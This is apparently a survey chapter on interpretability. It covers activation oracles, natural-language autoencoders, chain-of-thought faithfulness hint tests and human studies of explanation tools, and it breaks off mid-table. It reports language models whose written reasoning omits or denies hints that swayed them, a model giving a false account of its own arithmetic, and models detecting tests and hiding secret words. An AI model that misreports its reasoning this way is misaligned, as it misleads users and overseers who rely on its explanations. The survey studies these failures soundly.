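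A failed exchange is harder to interpret. In another experiment, exchanges worked well for countries but poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly present in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may process small numbers by another route, or may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture. They also report that they can't make sense of some readouts, and that a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related.

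Changing an activation can also produce combinations that never occur in normal use, as hiding part of a photograph does. A large enough push towards "California" might make a model mention the state regardless of what the original activation stood for. The Dallas test avoids this problem because the predicted answer was "Sacramento", not "California".

### Known and unknown concepts

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders against other methods on two tasks: making a language model write about a chosen concept, and detecting a concept in the model's activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best on the first task. On the second, a simple method did well. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

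*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for steering. It reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using material from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites and two layers of the model Gemma-2-9b-it. The disagreement may partly be about how to choose a feature, since steering with a badly labelled feature fails even if the dictionary contains a better one. Such a failure still counts against the method for someone who relies on the labels.

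Kenny Peng and colleagues offer a different defence in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples of it and doesn't need a dictionary. A dictionary might be more valuable when nobody knows what to look for, as with the cue for sex in retinal photographs. AxBench doesn't test this use, because it starts from named concepts.

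The clearest success in finding unknown concepts used concept vectors rather than sparse autoencoders. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn from example positions and that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge.

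Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in further examples, they did better on new positions. The sample was small, and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. But testing whether players can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves is better than asking whether a label sounds right. The players learned from positions and moves, so the concepts were useful without anyone having to put them into words.

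### Training models to describe activations

Recent methods skip the dictionary and train a language model to describe another model's activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations from one model into a second copy of it and ask a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The prompt has a placeholder for each inserted vector *v*, and the researchers change the oracle's own activation *h* at that position to

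*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

so that the added vector always has the same length as *h*. They trained the oracles on about a million examples for which they knew the right answer, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For models that hinted at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three types of secret, however, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

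An oracle that answers correctly may have read the concept from the activations, or it may have worked out the original text and answered from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this second possibility, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate.

To guard against text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a person's name. The text contained no clue to the person's favourite food, so an oracle could not name it just by recovering the text. For the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. This is evidence that oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but most answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess and were not trained to express uncertainty.

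Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One model, the verbalizer, writes a short description *d* of an activation *a*, and another, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of

‖*a* − *R*(*d*)‖²

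This method resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English sentences instead of feature strengths. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the preceding text, because the two models otherwise tended to produce nonsense. They also penalized it for drifting too far from that initial style. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions led to at least one discovery that the researchers confirmed independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in it that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, access to the descriptions made AI agents better at finding the cause of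 a fault implanted in a model, while access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

### Detecting invented descriptions

Anthropic says it counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that this only requires the description to identify the activation. Someone can single out a person in a room as "the man with the martini" even if his glass contains water, and a description can likewise identify an activation while being false.

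*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides direct evidence for this objection. The study replaced one claim in each description with a false one. A program matching descriptions with 40 activations succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the altered ones. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting a description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

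The reason is partly geometric. Reconstructions are never exact, and the false claims moved them almost at right angles to the existing error. If the error has a length of 10 and a false claim moves the reconstruction by 1 at a right angle to it, the new error is √101, or about 10.05. Training therefore only weakly discourages the false claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in their own descriptions, and the rate stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. They could check claims about the input against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction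 more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Another check is to ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that are sufficiently consistent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes work that reduced invented answers this way, and cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Repetition can expose random guesses, but an oracle may repeat the same mistake, and a vague answer such as "the text concerns a person" will be consistent but tell the user almost nothing.

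Claims about what the model was planning or believed cannot be checked against the text, but researchers can test them by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This might only show that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely.

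They avoided that problem in a second test. The model's instructions suggested that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but not that this makes the activation a belief about rewards. The edit may have worked like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized.

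The same dispute arises over whether models know that researchers are testing them. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's own text never did. Such mentions appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic generally reduced the mentions. This is good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from normal use. However, as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that stood for "artificial-sounding prompt" would have responded in the same way. Deciding between the two names would require prompts that sound artificial but give no indication of being a test.

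## Language models that explain their own answers

Oracles and verbalizers need special training and access to a model's activations, which few people outside AI companies and research groups have. But anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is called a self-explanation, and reading it takes no knowledge of baselines or dictionaries. However, it can be wrong about the model without any sign of the error in the text.

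### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has written. So it matters whether the model gives its reasons before or after its answer.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a chain of thought, often a long one. A model computes its answer partly from this text, so changing a step can change the answer. If a user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the explanation can't have influenced that answer.

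A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what its answer depended on. Suppose a user says they suspect appendicitis, and the model writes that pain on the right side points to appendicitis, then gives that diagnosis. The diagnosis depends on the written sentence, but it may also depend directly on the user's remark. The remark may also be why the model wrote about the pain and not about the patient's normal temperature.

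The model computes each word of either kind of text as it would compute any other text, and no separate procedure looks up the activations behind the answer and translates them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which makes genuine introspection unlikely. This is somewhat too strong. Attention lets a model draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, so information about how it reached an answer could get into the explanation, though nothing ensures that it does.

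Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that such requests can raise or lower accuracy. The reasons given may then concern a different decision from the one the model would have made without the request.

### Why training favours plausible accounts

Language models first learn to predict the next token in text that people wrote. If nearly every explanation of two-digit addition in that text describes carrying the one, a model minimizes its loss by describing carrying too, whatever method it uses to add. In later training, developers reward responses that people rate highly. Because these raters can't see the model's activations, they can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible but not whether it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes explanations even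 more likely to match what the user already believes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its computation. The researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found several paths working in parallel. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

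Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The question was also a little ambiguous, since a pupil asked "how did you get that?" will normally show the standard method. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the network may contain steps that nobody has seen. Still, the model's explanation left out both of the paths the researchers found.

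Written reasoning can go wrong in a similar way. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step that corresponded to the square root of 64, as the written reasoning implied. For the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily compute, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's written steps went from a cosine of 0.8 to the answer, but it had obtained the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's suggestion.

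Tracing a model's computation takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so most researchers test self-explanations by changing the input instead of examining the model's internals.

### Checking whether the explanation mentions a known influence

The usual experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set it out as follows. The researcher first records the model's answer to the question *x*. They then choose one of the other options at random, *L*ₕ, and put a hint *h* in front of the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is *L*ₕ. If the model switches to *L*ₕ, they examine its new reasoning *c*ₕ:

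score = 1 if *c*ₕ mentions *h*, and 0 if it does not

Suppose the model switches to the suggested option on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in its explanations for 10 of those 40. The rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected those answers.

This resembles the tests that plant a shortcut in an image network, because the researcher knows what changed the output. Unlike those tests, it does not require training a new network.

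Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach for written reasoning in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often switched to a wrong option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Both models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

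In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which such models sometimes wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had influenced their answers.

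Later models seem to do better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two methods to score whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the same kind of test: a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge, and a two-stage procedure. The Sonnet judge found an acknowledgement in 89.9% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. The two-stage procedure gave rates of 97.6%, 94.8% and 37.1%, respectively.

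Two judges of the same experiment differ by 20 percentage points on how often DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints, and even the lower figure is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported for a model of that name. Different hints, questions and definitions of "mention" could all contribute. A single rate is therefore not very informative about a model unless it is reported with the conditions under which it was measured.

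These rates matter to developers who use monitors, which are people or programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

The test can also count a faithful explanation as unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can give different answers on different runs, and that even removing a comma can change an answer. If adding any sentence made a model switch to a particular wrong option on 4% of questions, and adding the hint made it switch on 20%, a fifth of the switches would have nothing to do with the hint's content. Explanations that leave out the hint could be right in those cases. Researchers can estimate this share by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

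Comprehensiveness tests, which delete the words that an explanation names, are harder to interpret for language models than for small classifiers. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that a model may still classify a text as favourable after every favourable word is deleted, because it can rely on what it learned in training. They conclude that the test is unreliable, but also say that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation. Both can be true, because the deletion creates a new task, which the model may solve differently.

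### When an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava make the more basic objection that a short explanation can't include everything that affected an answer, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. In their view, the hint test measures only whether a model reports one known influence.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three sets of questions. The hints were the professor's opinion, a suggestion hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual criterion, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful for every combination of model, question set and hint.

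The researchers then applied two other tests to the explanations that had failed. The first replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered to it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations, and for one model with the black squares the share reached 60%. The second test trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

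They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Here is an invented example, with the probability that a model assigns to the suggested option:

| Question | Reasoning in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.50 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the effect through the reasoning is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect through the reasoning was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even when the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The formatting hint mostly worked directly, and the black squares mostly worked through the reasoning.

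These results refute the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. In the example, the hint shaped the reasoning, which shaped the answer, but a reader would believe that the answer rested on the facts in the text. Leaving out a factor that changed the answer is a serious distortion. Similarly, a paid expert's one-sided report may decide a court case while hiding the payment.

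Another of their experiments sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. If *n* responses switched to the suggested option and *c* of them mentioned the hint, that chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the reasoning is often incomplete and not unfaithful. But the chance has to rise with *k* whenever some responses mention the hint. If one response in ten does, at least one of 16 will do so about 81% of the time. They reply that the figure barely rose for the other two kinds of hint, though this could simply mean that the models almost never mention them. And a user normally sees one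 explanation, not 16.

The 80% figure has its own weakness. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and compared its answers with their own annotations. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31% of the actual mentions. It agreed with the annotations in 80% of cases, but if mentions are rare, a model can reach that level by nearly always answering "no". The researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions stayed the same.

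### Predicting a model from its explanations

Hint tests also stop working when models stop following hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises this objection and notes that the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 said Anthropic had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. The paper's own test measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's response to a slightly different question.

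For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains why. The observer, which is another language model, sees the description and the answer, then a second description that differs in one or two respects, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

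gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This removed 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a gain of 34.7%. The gain would be 100% if the explanations made every prediction right, and negative if they made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. The second question in each pair came from the same data set as the first instead of being an artificial edit, which avoids many of the unrealistic inputs that trouble attribution methods. Five observers made the predictions, and the accuracies below are averages over all five:

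| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

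All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Letting two of these models reason at greater length had little effect.

The mean gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

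Some of the error comes from the models' inconsistency, since no explanation can help anyone predict an answer that changes at random. The researchers estimated this by asking two models the same questions many times. An observer that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared explanations addressed to the user with the models' written reasoning. The explanations were more helpful, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. The prompt asked the models to name the important factors when explaining their answers, and an observer may also have trouble finding those factors in a long text. A reader can therefore learn less from text that feeds into the answer than from a summary.

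### Explanations that mislead every observer

The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, which the researchers call highly misleading. This share was about 15% for the smallest model and about 7% for the most capable ones.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men, although the same principle still favoured continuing. Anyone who had relied on its explanation would therefore have expected the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

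This looks like a hidden preference about gender, but the wider pattern doesn't suggest that models generally conceal such preferences. In predictions of income, changes of education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation, but changes of race, sex or age were not. For breast cancer, the share of highly misleading explanations was 1.83 times as high when radiation therapy differed between the two patients as when it didn't. Misleading explanations may result more from difficulty describing how complicated factors are used than from concealment of sensitive ones.

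The 7% figure is an upper limit on how often an explanation caused a unanimous error. Some observers would have been wrong even without one, for example because the model's answer to the second question was erratic. If five observers were each wrong 18% of the time independently, all five would be wrong in only about 0.02% of cases, so their errors clearly have shared causes. These might include the explanation or an unusual question.

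### Whether predictive help amounts to faithfulness

An explanation might help an observer just by making it more cautious about predicting that the model's answer will change. Without explanations, the five observers predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 12% to 20%. Almost any confident set of reasons could have this effect, whether or not it described the model.

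The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The model's own explanation always helped more, but not by much:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
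| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted each model's answer about this second employee correctly when they used that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

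*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. This is reasonable, particularly because the difference also appeared for the Gemma models, which don't write reasoning first and so couldn't have copied from it. But between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when a model with no access to the first one's activations wrote the explanation. Most of the benefit therefore requires only a good guess about which factors such models use. A guess can be correct, so the explanations may still be faithful, but the evidence for self-knowledge rests on the remaining 2 to 4 percentage points.

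The experiment also mixes the two kinds of self-explanation, because the researchers randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation comes first, the model may choose an answer to fit it.

As with the two staircase networks, even a perfect gain would not show how the model computes its answers. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would let someone who had never learned to add predict the model's answer to every similar sum, as long as the model adds correctly, but it is still a false account of how the model adds. The two accounts might differ only in the mistakes we would expect from each. Forgetting to carry gives 85, whereas combining an estimate that is too high with the right last digit could give 105.

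When self-explanations help predict a model's answers, this is thus evidence that they are faithful in the narrower sense of describing how outputs depend on inputs, but only for the inputs that the researchers varied. A self-explanation may correctly name a patient's age and cholesterol but fail to mention that the model also tends to agree with its user. If no question in the data contains a user's opinion, this omission can't lower the gain in predictive accuracy. A hint test would reveal the omission, so the two lines of research can reach very different conclusions about similar models without either being wrong.

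*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that an average gain isn't enough where a single failure could be serious. Its questions also gave models no obvious reason to conceal anything, so the results might not apply to models that have such a reason.

### Acting on a self-explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, meaning that they can help people make better decisions. Plausibility is the easiest of the three to achieve, and readers often find the reasons for a wrong answer persuasive. It also depends on the reader, since a doctor may notice the flaws in a technical explanation that convinces a patient.

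The paper proposes three uses for language models. A model could translate the output of another method, such as a list of Shapley values, into plain language. It could present arguments for and against a decision that a person then makes. Several models could also argue for different views, so that a group considers more possibilities. The paper contains no experiments that test these uses.

In the first use, the language model puts another method's explanation into words, so its text can't be more faithful than the original method and may be less so. If a list of scores gives income −0.3, the model might write that the applicant's low income caused the refusal, although the score only compares the applicant with a baseline. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend fixed output formats and a separate step to verify the text.

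Their position on faithfulness is less clear. They say that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. The second view makes sense for a doctor choosing between diagnoses. If an explanation is that a normal white blood cell count makes appendicitis less likely, the doctor can check the count and judge the inference regardless of whether the model relied on either.

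They also suggest that people could use self-explanations to audit or contest automated decisions, for which faithfulness is essential. A model may reject a loan applicant because of their postcode but give a convincing explanation based on their debts. Checking this explanation against the applicant's bank statements would confirm the debts but not reveal the effect of the postcode. To find that effect, an auditor would have to change the postcode and run the model again.

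## What people conclude from explanations

Most people who receive an explanation only read it before they accept the output, correct it or put the model into use, though an auditor can also change an input such as a postcode and run the model again. Readers can misunderstand a faithful explanation or believe an unfaithful one. Tests that randomize a network's weights or hide parts of its input don't involve readers, so only experiments with people can show how often either happens.

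### Readable models and missed errors

A linear model's formula, shown with its coefficients, is a perfectly faithful explanation because it is the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used such formulas to test whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, except for one apartment on which the two formulas differed, so only the presentation could cause differences between these groups.

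In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments in New York and then assessed twelve new ones. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which was invented, with three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both were too high.

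Seeing a model's two-feature formula made people better at guessing its predictions. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have helped, since participants with a model were more accurate than the 252 participants who had none, but less accurate than the model itself.

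For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the excessive prediction than people who didn't. For the one with two bathrooms, which had a real sale price, seeing a formula led to worse estimates, and people with no model did better than those who had one. An experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels gave nearly the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew that they would receive any advice, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

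weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's prediction. Someone who revises an estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 gives the model a weight of 0.5. People who saw the two-feature formula gave the model about as much weight as people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. However, those who saw a formula corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had looked closely at the apartments before the coefficients could distract them.

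The fourth experiment supports this interpretation. When a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing a formula essentially disappeared. A warning is a simple remedy, but whoever writes it needs a way to recognize unusual cases, and the formula did not provide one.

These findings depend on only two apartments, both with unusually many bathrooms. A heatmap may also overwhelm people less than eight coefficients do, so the size of the effect might differ for other explanations. But the experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it makes a mistake.

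### Accepting right and wrong advice

A person and an AI system achieve complementary performance if they are more accurate together than either is alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues observe in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. They therefore ran user studies on three data sets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice led to complementary performance, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

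Higher acceptance can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a person who rejects its advice always gives the other answer:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90% | 40% | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| With explanations | 95% | 60% | 76 + 8 = 84 |

The person gains four correct decisions by accepting more of the correct advice and loses four by accepting more of the wrong advice. If the AI had been right on 95 of the 100 decisions, the same changes in acceptance rates would have raised the number of correct decisions from 88.5 to about 92. The explanations would then seem to help, even though the person had become worse at spotting the AI's errors.

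This could account for the more favourable earlier results. It also means a study has to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, because overall accuracy can't show whether people learned anything from the explanations. Greater acceptance helps when an AI is much more accurate than its users, but it defeats the purpose of having a person there to catch the AI's errors.

Explanations written by language models may have the same effect, since readers often find the reasons for a wrong answer persuasive. Ajwani and colleagues call this adversarial helpfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite 2026 studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues as evidence that it happens.

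An explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful, since a model might misjudge a patient's symptoms and report the misjudgement accurately. People don't always act on reasons they find persuasive, so ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence of harm than Bansal and colleagues' finding about which recommendations people accepted.

### Data scientists and standard tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how people who build models for a living read explanations. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received a data set, a trained model and one of two widely used tools. One tool was SHAP, applied to a model built from many decision trees. The other was a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Both models predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more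 than $50,000.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The models therefore learned a strong association between being 38 and having a high income, and the plots showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant accepted the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

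The plots were faithful in this respect, because the models did give 38-year-olds higher scores. The participants mistook a fault in the data for a fact about income. They also missed other faults. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names, and three noticed that two features both recorded education. Yet on average they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

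Kaur and colleagues then used the same data and tools to survey 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the normal plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, roughly two thirds considered it ready.

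Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in plots explaining single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for plots of overall importance. About half misunderstood the axes completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

The tools did help some people, who treated an odd result as a reason to investigate rather than as an answer. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. Participants with more experience also read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience wasn't essential, as one participant with only two months of it worried about a spike in the late thirties.

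The survey could not show whether the tools made people's judgements worse, because everyone in it had one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added a control group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model and a version of the same census data. Four groups had explanations, either as fixed plots or in an interactive tool. The control group had a programming notebook without ready-made explanations.

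| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| GAM, fixed plots | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP, fixed plots | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| GAM, interactive | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| SHAP, interactive | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The groups with explanations did little better than that.

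According to the paper, people settled for an answer that seemed good enough. In one question, participants saw each feature's contribution for one person and had to say whether the model predicted a high income, which required adding up the contributions. One tempting wrong answer was based on a single large negative contribution, the model's starting value, which stood out in the plot. Most wrong answers were similarly based on what was visually obvious. The interactive tools, which should have encouraged exploration, took more effort than the fixed plots but did not improve accuracy.

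The control group also had some access to explanations. Its members could open a hint for each question, and the hint for the question about contributions contained the same plot that the other groups saw. They opened 3.1 of the five hints on average, compared with about 1.5 in the groups with fixed plots. They also read more documentation and wrote more code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that finished plots discourage people from working things out than that the plots contain nothing useful.

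### Recognizing that a model relies on something irrelevant

Some concept-based methods explain a classification with images instead of scores. They show other images from the data set that activate the model in a similar way, so a reader can see what the images have in common. If every image has the same background, the model has probably used the background.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people recognize this as a problem. Their 59 participants saw images of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous and five pictures to explain it. A feature matched the original image in either all five pictures or only two or three. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

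| Feature | Average rating if it always matched | Average rating if it varied |
|---|---|---|
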